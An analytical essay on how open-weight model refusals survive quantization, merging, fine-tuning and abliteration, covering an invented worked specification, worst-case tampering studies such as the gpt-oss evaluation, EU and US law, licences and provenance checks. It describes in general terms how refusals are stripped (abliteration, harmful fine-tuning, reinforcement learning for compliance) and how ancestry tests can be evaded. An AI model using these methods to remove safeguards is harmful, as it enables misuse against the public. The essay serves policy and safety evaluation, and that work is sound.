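The specification below uses illustrative numbers for an invented 30-billion-parameter chat model. The model normally runs 8 experts per token, and its developer filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data. "Refusal score" means the share of 1,500 held-out harmful requests that the model does not fulfil.

| Promise | Safety property | Supported changes | Budget | Margin | Test |
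|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Refusal score | Conversion to 8 bits or Q4_K_M with a named tool and version | One conversion, no retraining | Loss under 3 points | Same requests to the original and the copy |
| Limited | Refusal score, plain and under a named jailbreak | Running fewer experts | At least 6 of the 8 | Loss under 5 points | Same requests with 6, 7 and 8 experts |
| Limited | Refusal score | LoRA fine-tuning on three named datasets, with 5% of examples from the developer's safety set, then Q4_K_M | Rank 16, 1,000 steps | Loss under 5 points | Three seeds per dataset, checked every 250 steps and after conversion |
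| Limited | Refusal score, plain and under named jailbreak templates | Merging with one or two of ten listed fine-tunes | Strength 0.5 each | Loss under 5 points | All 55 merges |
| Limited | Share of hazardous-biology questions answered wrongly, with no options shown | Training on hazardous biology, with no documents in the prompt | 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | Loss under 5 points | Two full and two LoRA runs; the worst checkpoint counts |
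| Disclosure only | Ability to help with biological weapons and hacking | Abliteration, prefilling and harmful fine-tuning | $1 million of computing and an expert team | None promised; the developer sets a release threshold in advance | Worst-case evaluation before release |
| Disclosure only | Refusal score | Pruning, layer removal, distillation and all other merges | None | None promised | Published results for a few sample copies |

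The limited and full promises cover copies that keep at least 85% of the original's score on a general test. Planted flaws have no row because the developer has no copy to test.

The compressed copies have a tighter limit than the merges because there are only two of them. If 10% of labels change at random, a copy with no real loss has about a 98% chance of meeting a 3-point limit. Merges probably change more labels, and there are 55 of them. If 20% of labels changed, a merge with no real loss would have about an 83% chance of meeting the same limit, so it would almost never happen that all 55 passed. With a 5-point limit, each would have a 99.6% chance, and all 55 would pass about 82% of the time if their results were independent. The developer should therefore decide in advance how to retest a merge that narrowly fails.

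The model may fail some rows outright. The fine-tuning row is at risk because safety examples have had mixed results, and the biology row is at risk because its evidence comes from models less than a quarter of this model's size. If the model fails a row, the developer should narrow that row or move the change to disclosure only, and publish the failed result either way.

### Why disclosure requires a worst-case evaluation

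Disclosing only that someone could remove the safeguards is of little use. People also need to know what the model could do without them, and tests of the released model don't show this because its refusals hide its capabilities.

Dombrowski and colleagues built the Safety Gap Toolkit to measure the difference. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" as

accuracy × compliance,

where accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that the model gets right, and compliance is the share of 283 requests about biological weapons that it fulfils. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters before and after removing their refusals. They used abliteration on all but the largest, which was too big for their hardware, and also fine-tuned models on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers.

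Before removal, most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, so the product of compliance and accuracy stayed below 0.05 for models of very different sizes. Removal raised compliance to as much as 95% and barely changed accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. At 95% compliance, the product would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. The gap between the products before and after removal also widened with size in the Qwen2.5 family. A developer that tested only the released models would have missed this growth.

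The product is a rough measure, and it probably makes small models look more dangerous than they are. A model can score well above chance on this biology test without knowing the subject, so a score of 55% may mean very little. If so, real danger rises more steeply with size than the product does. Multiple-choice accuracy also doesn't show that a model could guide someone through an experiment.

The removal method matters too. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, while abliteration left it about the same. A tester who tried only fine-tuning could underestimate the quality of the model an attacker would get.

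### The gpt-oss evaluation

An attacker can also train a model to be better at causing harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested for this before releasing gpt-oss-120b. The company assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

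They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This reduced refusals to nearly zero, and with some tuning the model kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser, answer specialist questions, and find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges that involve breaking into a system or program to find a hidden piece of text.

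On one test of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the biology training, the model scored above the human expert baseline, though it still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing.

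Training the model for hacking achieved little. It had never refused the hacking tests, so refusals were not hiding any ability, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field.

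This is a demanding test by the standards of the field, but it may still understate the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have added more ability. They also explain why filtering seemed to have so little effect. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets, but o4-mini, a similar model trained without that halving, did about as well on biology. The comparison shows that halving the data had little effect, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of removing an entire subject.

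OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add to the risk from existing open models, and found that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near its level. Such comparisons can mislead over time because small increases add up. If each new model is allowed to score 3 points above the best existing one, ten releases in a row could add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues both warn about this accumulation. The specification should therefore set the release threshold at a fixed level of ability.

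A developer today also can't rely on OpenAI's reassuring hacking results, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is far more capable than gpt-oss was in August 2025.

### Whether other developers publish such tests

Casper and colleagues' survey found tampering tests only for gpt-oss, but at least one other developer has since reported a worst-case study. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study of the company's Inkling models, run alongside internal tests and reviews by four outside organisations. The company concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether features such as image and audio input, or the ease of customising the models, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

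Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without its hacking cut is not a worst-case test. These two cases are too few to show how common worst-case testing is in 2026.

### Who should bear more of the burden

People who want more from developers usually start from the fact that release is irreversible, which makes it the last point at which one decision can protect everyone. Bengio and colleagues argue that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should not release open weights without evaluating the risks, including extra tests that account for people removing the protections. This is a strong argument for worst-case evaluation but a weaker one for promising that protections will survive modification, because irreversibility doesn't make an ineffective defence work.

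The argument for giving modifiers more responsibility is that they choose the change, the data and the use. Thinking Machines Lab argues that people doing the work know best what AI should do, and should be able to shape their models directly. If they have that freedom, it seems fair that they also answer for the results. But how much they should answer for depends on what they can reasonably know. When a company fine-tunes a model on its own records, only that company can test the result. Someone who converts a model with a standard tool has little reason to suspect that its refusals will change. Modifiers should therefore bear more responsibility for fine-tuning than for routine compression.

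Others worry that promises and hardening could do harm. Casper and colleagues warn that, without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. People might trust a model because it resisted every attack in its specification, even though it would fail against the next one. Hardening could also hinder research, because outsiders would find it harder to run worst-case evaluations on a model that strongly resisted retraining. The release of DeepSeek's R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier, while some developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith testing.

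These are good reasons to keep promises narrow and to give researchers explicit permission to attack the model. They don't rule out hardening, but a developer should have to show that its benefits outweigh these drawbacks. So far, the evidence for hardening refusals is poor.

### Releasing in stages

Disclosure isn't always enough. Suppose the worst-case evaluation finds that the 30-billion-parameter model, without its refusals, gives novices real help with a biological weapon. The developer would need to promise that the refusals will hold, but it can't. Publishing the finding with the weights would only tell attackers what they could get, so the developer should withhold the weights.

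A developer that hasn't released the weights can still give people some access. Thinking Machines Lab suggests options such as a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders, and proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. Hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on the developer's servers, would be especially useful for writing a specification. The developer could see what data people use and measure how much less often their models refuse, instead of guessing which datasets to test. Casper and colleagues note that a developer at this stage will usually want to leave the training data unrestricted so that it can observe realistic misuse. But a patient attacker can wait for the weights, so a trial without incidents doesn't prove that a full release would be safe.

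Stages also have to last long enough to produce evidence. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own services on 23 October 2026 and said it would release the weights by 4 November. Twelve days is enough to find some faults, but not to run a long series of retraining attacks or prepare many defences. Stages that last too long are also a problem, because defenders need experience with models that are still close to the frontier.

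Technical compromises between closed and open release are not yet practical for a model of this size. A developer could keep some layers on its own servers and release the rest, but the user's computer would have to contact the server for every token. In research on small models, attackers have easily reconstructed small hidden portions, and according to Casper and colleagues, researchers don't understand well how the difficulty grows with model size. A developer could also release an encrypted model that runs only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current systems handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size needed here.

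Holding a model back also achieves less if a competitor releases a similar one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. The paper proposes tying each level of openness to demonstrated safety, with safety institutes and other outside experts helping to define the thresholds.

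## How the law divides responsibility

Neither EU nor US law requires a developer to state which modifications its model's safety should survive. Laws do help determine who must document and test a modified copy, and who pays if it injures someone. Some of the most specific rules are only guidance, which no court has to follow.

| Instrument | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
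| European Commission guidelines on those rules | Guidance | Published July 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Published July 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Binding through national laws | Covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | Failed bill | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding state law | In force since January 2026 |
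| New York's RAISE Act | State law | Signed December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 |

Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that an amending law in July postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 or later. The dates for general-purpose models did not change.

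### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free, so a hobbyist who uploads a fine-tune may have no duties.

The Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

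Take the invented 30-billion-parameter model from the worked specification, and suppose its developer trained it with 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is then 2 × 10²⁴. A common approximation for the operations in a training run is

6 × parameters × tokens,

so fine-tuning this model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 110,000 times less than the threshold. To reach it, a modifier would have to train on about 11 trillion tokens.

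| Change to the 30-billion-parameter model | Training operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization or abliteration | Little or none | Far below |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 110,000 times less |
| Hostile training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ | 37,000 times less |
| Continued pretraining on 1 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²³ | 11 times less |

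A modifier who can't be expected to know the original figure, and can't estimate it, uses a fallback threshold. The fallback is one third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models. In the example, the fallback is one sixtieth of the real threshold, but still about 1,900 times the number of operations used in the fine-tuning.

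The rules are less clear for merged models. The Commission counts the compute used to train the ingredient models toward a merged model's cumulative training compute, but the guidelines do not specify how to count pretraining that the ingredients share. Counting it once seems sensible, and merging two light fine-tunes would then add almost nothing to the total. Counting it twice would give a merge of two descendants of the example model a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to trigger the Act's presumption of systemic risk, even if the merge took minutes.

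Responsibility for a distilled model depends on where the student model starts. Someone who trains a student from random weights has made a new model, and is its provider if it is general-purpose and they place it on the market. A student that starts from another company's pretrained model looks more like a modification of that model. The compute used to train the teacher doesn't count in either case.

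When modifications are measured by compute, quantization, abliteration, and nearly all merges and fine-tunes do not give the modifier a provider's duties, although any of them can change how often a model refuses.

### Why the Commission chose compute

The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change a model enough to justify new documentation, and to use enough data to raise copyright questions. It set the threshold as a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more computing in a larger model, so people modifying larger models would reach a fixed threshold with less data. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold today, and says it may revise its approach.

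Another reason is that, in the Commission's view, the original provider of a model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change that risk. This suggests that the original provider should account for smaller modifications, though the guidelines don't say so explicitly. Quantization and abliteration are both small by this measure and easy to foresee.

The one-third figure is not decisive, because the guidelines are not binding, each case needs its own assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In principle, an edit that used little compute but greatly increased systemic risk could make the modifier a provider. But the questions and answers that the European Commission published alongside the guidelines describe modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when the modification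 uses more than one third of the original compute. Someone who abliterates a model therefore has little reason to expect the Commission to treat them as a provider.

Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the one-third test leaves too much out. They were responding to a 2025 consultation draft that already contained it. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech, and nobody has to evaluate the result if only the original provider has duties. They would keep the compute threshold but add a "consequence scan", a structured review of what a change could make worse. Editing weights to remove refusals would normally count as a substantial modification under their test, however little compute it took.

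They also considered presuming that every fine-tune is substantial until tests show otherwise, but concluded that this would burden firms that can't run such tests. Their dataset scan takes fewer resources, but it could miss unintended losses of safety. They suggest that fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concern, yet in experiments, fine-tuning on harmless instruction data has removed much of a model's refusal behaviour. Reading the dataset would not reveal this loss, but running the same tests on the original and modified models and comparing the results would. They recommend this comparison too, and a survival requirement relies on it.

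The consultation draft also included a rule against splitting development among several companies. According to Hacker and Holweg, a modifier would have taken on systemic-risk duties if the added compute brought the total above 10²⁵ operations. The final guidelines on modifiers don't include this rule. Someone who adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the added compute is less than a third of the original. The Commission could still designate the resulting model as one with systemic risk.

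A modifier who does become a provider has to document only the modification and its training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

### What the original developer owes

Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk only if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The example model took fewer, so unless the Commission designates it as a systemic risk, its developer has no duty under the systemic-risk rules to evaluate it for dangerous capabilities or make its safeguards last.

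Releasing it as open source can reduce the duties further. The developer is then exempt from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, and a developer outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. To qualify, the developer must

- publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, including the model's capabilities and limitations
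- use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model
- not charge for any of this, directly or indirectly.

A licence that limits use to research or requires extra permission above a certain number of users doesn't qualify, though proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) lists contract terms that providers of commercial models could impose on modifiers, such as audit rights and limits on fine-tuning, but warns that such terms could cause problems for open-source models.

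Modifiers need to know what the developer tested, but the exemption removes the developer's duty to prepare much of the documentation of that testing. A statement of the model's limitations could include how much refusal rates fall after common modifications, but the guidelines do not require this.

The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including after release. They can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, and those who don't sign it must show compliance by other means. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

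That chapter is the closest EU text to a survival requirement. Signatories commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, given how they release the model. They also have to consider how vulnerable the model is to having its guardrails removed, and their evaluations should draw out its abilities about as well as a realistic misuser could. For open weights, that amounts to a worst-case evaluation. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the possible safeguards include training the model to refuse and phasing in access, starting with an API. The duty to secure the weights against theft ends once the developer has published them.

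The Code specifies neither an attack budget nor a maximum harmful-compliance rate. A signatory has to decide what "sufficiently robust" means and justify that decision to the EU's AI Office. Refusal training alone would hardly justify releasing the weights of a model that is dangerous without its refusals.

The EU's July amendments banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown, the ban also covers placing a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such use, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether a safeguard that an adapter can remove counts as a reasonable measure.

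### Who pays when someone is hurt

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates the EU's product liability rules, which make manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products even if the manufacturer was not at fault. EU countries must write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026. They cover software, including AI systems, but only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data. Discrimination and purely financial losses fall under other laws.

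Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model into a health chatbot, the training weakens the model's refusals, and a user is injured after following the chatbot's advice on drug doses. The company is the chatbot's manufacturer, and it can't reduce the victim's claim by pointing out that someone else contributed to the harm. The model's developer could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component.

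The developer has two obvious defences. It can show that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model, but this depends on what counts as the defect. Even if the original model refused correctly in every test, a court could ask whether its refusals were defective from the start because they fail after foreseeable fine-tuning. The developer can also show that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may withhold this defence. It looks weak for harmless fine-tuning, since researchers reported in 2023 that such fine-tuning can reduce refusals.

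The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A university's model would often be exempt. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service might not be, because supply can be commercial even when it is free. If the model is exempt and the health company builds it into a product, the health company can be liable for the model's defects, but the developer can't.

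A modifier becomes a manufacturer by making a "substantial modification" outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying the product or putting it into service commercially. Where product safety law sets a threshold for what is substantial, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect, which would be difficult when fine-tuning has changed every weight.

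Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act and the directive to share one definition of substantial modification, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. That would be simpler, but the Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law. A fine-tune that uses a hundred-thousandth of the compute set by the one-third threshold could still be a substantial modification under the directive.

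These definitions could discourage developers from publishing a detailed specification. If a developer's first risk assessment covers a change, that change may not count as substantial under the fallback definition, and the modifier doesn't become a manufacturer by making it. A modification also counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. An open licence permits modification, so a claimant might argue that the developer consented to every modification. In the recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, the European Parliament and Council reject a similar argument about adding components. They say that a manufacturer doesn't consent to an addition just by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. A supported recipe for fine-tuning looks more like consent than a general licence does.

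A developer that doesn't specify which modifications its model's safety should survive could still be liable. Courts judge defects partly by reasonably foreseeable use, whatever the developer wrote down. They also consider how the product is presented, so a vague claim of robust safety could count against the developer. Warnings alone don't make an otherwise defective product safe, so disclosing that refusals may not survive pruning is honest and useful but doesn't remove liability.

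### The United States

California's SB 1047 came closest to making original developers responsible for modified copies of their models. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Its "covered model derivatives" included unmodified copies, copies modified without fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than a set amount of compute. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

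Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that compute threshold is 30% of the original training compute, close to the Commission's threshold of one third. SB 1047 was much clearer than the Commission about smaller changes. An abliterated copy would have remained a derivative of the original model, and the original developer would have had to plan for it.

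The bill required developers to take reasonable care. A developer might well have met that standard by testing its model with refusals removed and withholding the weights if the result was dangerous. Opponents argued that no developer can control what strangers do with its weights, but the bill did not require developers to guarantee the outcome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could miss dangerous smaller ones.

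SB 53, which he signed a year later, is a transparency law with no equivalent category of derivatives. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times the compute of the example model. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Releasing weights for others to modify counts as deployment, so the law covers open-weight developers. They have to describe their safeguards, but the law sets no standard for how long those safeguards should last once others have the weights.

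New York's RAISE Act is much like SB 53 after changes that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing it. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered some models distilled from frontier models, an unusual attempt to regulate capabilities passed on to a model with its own weights.

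No federal statute assigns responsibility for a modified open-weight model. Federal policy has come mostly from the executive branch. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight releases, and CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models after their release. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal the state laws SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but a court or Congress could override them.

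Ordinary state liability law applies in the meantime. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio case, unrelated to AI, in which the court held that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. Courts may treat downloadable weights differently from machinery, particularly when a third party has altered them. But a developer whose own tests showed how easy it was to remove its model's refusals would struggle to argue that the removal was unforeseeable.

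## What modifiers, hosts and deployers should check and disclose

The law requires little of most people who modify, distribute or run open-weight models, so a survival requirement is useful only if they repeat the developer's tests on their own copies. The checklist below is a proposal, and no law or platform currently requires all of it.

| Party | Check | Disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every supported change, before release | The requirement, a public test set, the original model's result on each request, and known failures |
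| Modifier | The exact base version; safety and usefulness compared with the original release | Every step in order, with tools, settings and type of data; test results; any safeguard removed on purpose |
| Host | Whether an upload contains what its page claims and descends from the model it names | Lineage, removed safeguards, missing tests, and reasons for takedowns |
| Deployer | The exact build in use, with its real settings, adapters and filters | Which build it runs, which filters surround it, and how to report a failure |

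The developer should publish the original model's result for each request, not just a total, because a paired test compares the original and modified models one request at a time. A modifier who has those results, the judge and the settings only has to run the modified copy. People can train on a published test set, so the developer should also leave a second, unpublished set with an outside tester, who can run it on the most popular copies.

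NVIDIA's model card *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) recommends the full-precision weights for fine-tuning, distillation and quantization, and directs people who want to deploy the model to a separate compressed file. A developer that invites these modifications can reasonably be expected to report how they affect refusals.

### One model through three modifications

In this example, which uses invented scores, the 30-billion-parameter model from the worked specification refuses or otherwise fails to fulfil 97.0% of a public set of 1,500 harmful requests. A clinic-software company fine-tunes it on consultation notes. A hobbyist merges the fine-tuned model with a storytelling model, someone else converts the merged model to 4 bits, and a health-advice app deploys that copy.

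| Copy | Refusal score | Change from previous copy | Change from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | 97.0% | | |
| Clinic fine-tune | 93.5% | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Merge with storytelling model | 90.5% | −3.0 | −6.5 |
| 4-bit conversion | 89.0% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

The developer's promises don't cover any of these copies, because the consultation notes are not among the three datasets it supports and the storytelling model is not on its list of ingredients. The developer was responsible for making those limits obvious and supplying the test.

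If 6.5% of labels changed, the 90% interval for the loss in the clinic company's copy runs from about 2.4 to 4.6 points. That is within the 5-point allowance, so the copy passes, but the company should notice that little of the allowance is left for the next modifier.

The hobbyist should catch the failure by comparing the merge with the original release, which shows a loss of 6.5 points. A comparison with the clinic fine-tune shows a tolerable loss of 3. The person who converts the merge adds little to the loss but should also check the total. Many conversions come from automated services that test nothing, so if a model failed its test or has no test result, the host should say so on the page of every model made from it until someone tests the new model.

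The app's developer is the last person who can catch the problem. The build used in the app fulfils 11% of harmful requests, against 3% for the model described on the original card. The developer can choose another build, try one of the repair methods for fine-tuned models, or add a filter. A filter that stops 90% of the harmful replies would reduce the rate to 1.1%. But if it also blocks 2% of harmless questions, an app that receives 10,000 harmless questions a day will block 200 of them.

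A deployer should run these tests with its own system prompt, sampling settings and number of active experts, and repeat them after changing any of these settings. It should also compare the file's checksum with the published one.

### What to write down

The hobbyist's record might read:

> The base model is the developer's 16-bit release, identified by checksum. The clinic company first fine-tuned it on private consultation notes, using LoRA at rank 16 for 800 steps. I then did a task-arithmetic merge with both ingredients at strength 0.5; the tool version and checksums are attached. I did not deliberately remove any safeguards, but I don't know whether anyone did so in the storytelling model. The share of harmful requests not fulfilled fell from 97.0% at release to 90.5% now, and the share of harmless requests refused fell from 4.0% to 3.2%. Testing was in English only.

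The gaps are worth recording too. A modifier who reads "unknown" will know to test the storytelling model separately, and a Korean company that reads "English only" will know that nobody has looked for the kind of loss Nikkumbh and colleagues found. The clinic company can describe the form of its notes without publishing any patient's data.

The exact version of the base model matters, so a family name such as "Llama 3" is not enough. Aharon and colleagues found that public collections include adapters made for a different version of the base model, with no warning to the user.

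A host can check some of this automatically. Quantization and most merges are repeatable calculations, so the host could rerun a declared recipe on a sample of the weights and compare the results. It can also check that the upload contains a model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an upload presented as a "tuned" Llama model that was actually a program for stealing passwords and keys. A later upload from the same account had no weights and drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The program ran when someone loaded the model with a setting that lets code from the repository run, so deployers should leave that setting off unless they have read the code.

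### Inferring ancestry from weights

When a page names no parent, or names the wrong one, the weights may still reveal it. Light fine-tuning moves weights only slightly, while models trained from different random starts have weights that match no better than chance. A simple test takes the same matrix from each model, A and B, and computes

s = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (‖A‖·‖B‖).

Identical matrices give s = 1. For unrelated matrices whose entries behave like random numbers centred on zero, s usually falls within about 1/√n of zero, where n is the number of entries. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix that is about 0.0002, so even a heavily altered descendant can have an s well above that range.

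The score is the same whichever model comes first, so it can't show which is the parent. It also can't show whether a descendant is safe, because an abliterated copy can be almost identical to the original.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the test by reordering the units inside the network, which scrambles the positions being compared without changing the model's output. Distilled and merged models are hard to trace too, and Casper and colleagues list measuring each parent's contribution to a merge as an unsolved problem. They also note that newer methods compare models through their outputs, which might help with distillation.

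A test with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would wrongly flag up to 3,000 repositories if a large host ran it once on each of 3 million. Checking an upload against the parent it names takes only one comparison. A host should therefore require uploaders to declare a parent, and use inference to check the declaration or investigate a complaint.

Developers can also watermark a model before release. They can train it to give a distinctive reply to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern to its weights. Other watermarks mark the generated text, but users can switch off those that depend on special generation software. Casper and colleagues report that watermarks meant to attribute text can become undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning. These watermarks are therefore least reliable on modified copies, whose origin is most often in doubt.

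Cryptographic proofs of training could, in principle, let a modifier prove that it had used a particular safety method or left out certain data. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of parameters currently takes far too much computation.

### Licences

A licence can prohibit removing safeguards, but terms differ widely and many popular models have no such prohibition. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers filter training data and train models to refuse requests, partly to enforce their usage rules. If someone removes the refusals, the written rules may be the only remaining restriction on what the model used to refuse.

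Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. Meta permits fine-tuning, including for languages it doesn't officially support, if the modifier follows the licence and the policy. Abliteration therefore seems to break the rule, while a translation fine-tune that accidentally weakens refusals does not.

NVIDIA's licence, as revised in October 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025), has stricter wording. A user's rights end automatically if they bypass a guardrail or reduce its efficacy without substituting a similar one that suits their use. The clause doesn't mention intent, so if refusal training counts as a guardrail, a careless 4-bit conversion that weakens refusals could end someone's licence. A deployer that replaced the lost refusals with a suitable filter might still comply.

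The agreement NVIDIA (2026) released in April has no such clause. The Linux Foundation has since announced that several NVIDIA model families, including Nemotron, would use the foundation's OpenMDW licence. *OpenMDW License Agreement, version 1.0*, as reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, lets people deal in the model "without restriction". Nemotron 3.5 Lightning uses version 1.1.

| Model or licence | May people modify it? | Rule on removing safeguards |
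|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Yes, within the use policy | Prohibits intentional removal |
| Gemma 2 | Yes, within Google's terms | Prohibits attempts to get around safety filters |
| NVIDIA licence, October 2025 | Yes | Rights end unless a similar guardrail replaces it |
| NVIDIA agreement, April 2026 | Yes | None |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, under OpenMDW 1.1 | Yes | None |
| gpt-oss and Qwen3, under Apache 2.0 | Yes | None |
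| DeepSeek-R1, under the MIT licence | Yes | None |

In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, warns that unfamiliar restrictions and unclear drafting create legal risks that ordinary open-source licences avoid. But a developer that chooses a permissive licence gives up its contractual grounds for objecting to an abliterated copy.

Permissive terms don't require the documentation proposed here either. Apache 2.0 requires people who distribute changed files to mark them as changed, but not to describe the changes or test the result. NVIDIA's April agreement requires modifiers to pass on the licence and existing notices, and to cover NVIDIA against claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. Covering those claims could be a serious liability for a small firm.

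If a licence prohibits removing safeguards, the developer can end the modifier's rights, sue, or ask a host to take the copy down. Hugging Face accepts takedown notices for intellectual property. According to ConductAtlas' annotated archive copy of the *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the uploader can file a counter-notice, and the complainant then has 14 US business days to take legal action. The developer might lose, because the extent to which copyright protects model weights is unsettled. It also can't enforce a licence against a private copy it doesn't know about.

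Such clauses probably restrain law-abiding people most. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* withheld its Gemma 2 models because of Google's terms, but a fraudster has little reason to follow them.

### Hugging Face's policy and the November investigation

Hugging Face's rules apply whatever licence the developer chose. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the company's ban on content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorized access to them, and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. Neither rule mentions models that have merely lost their refusals, though the company reserves the right to moderate other types of content as machine learning advances. It can remove content and close accounts.

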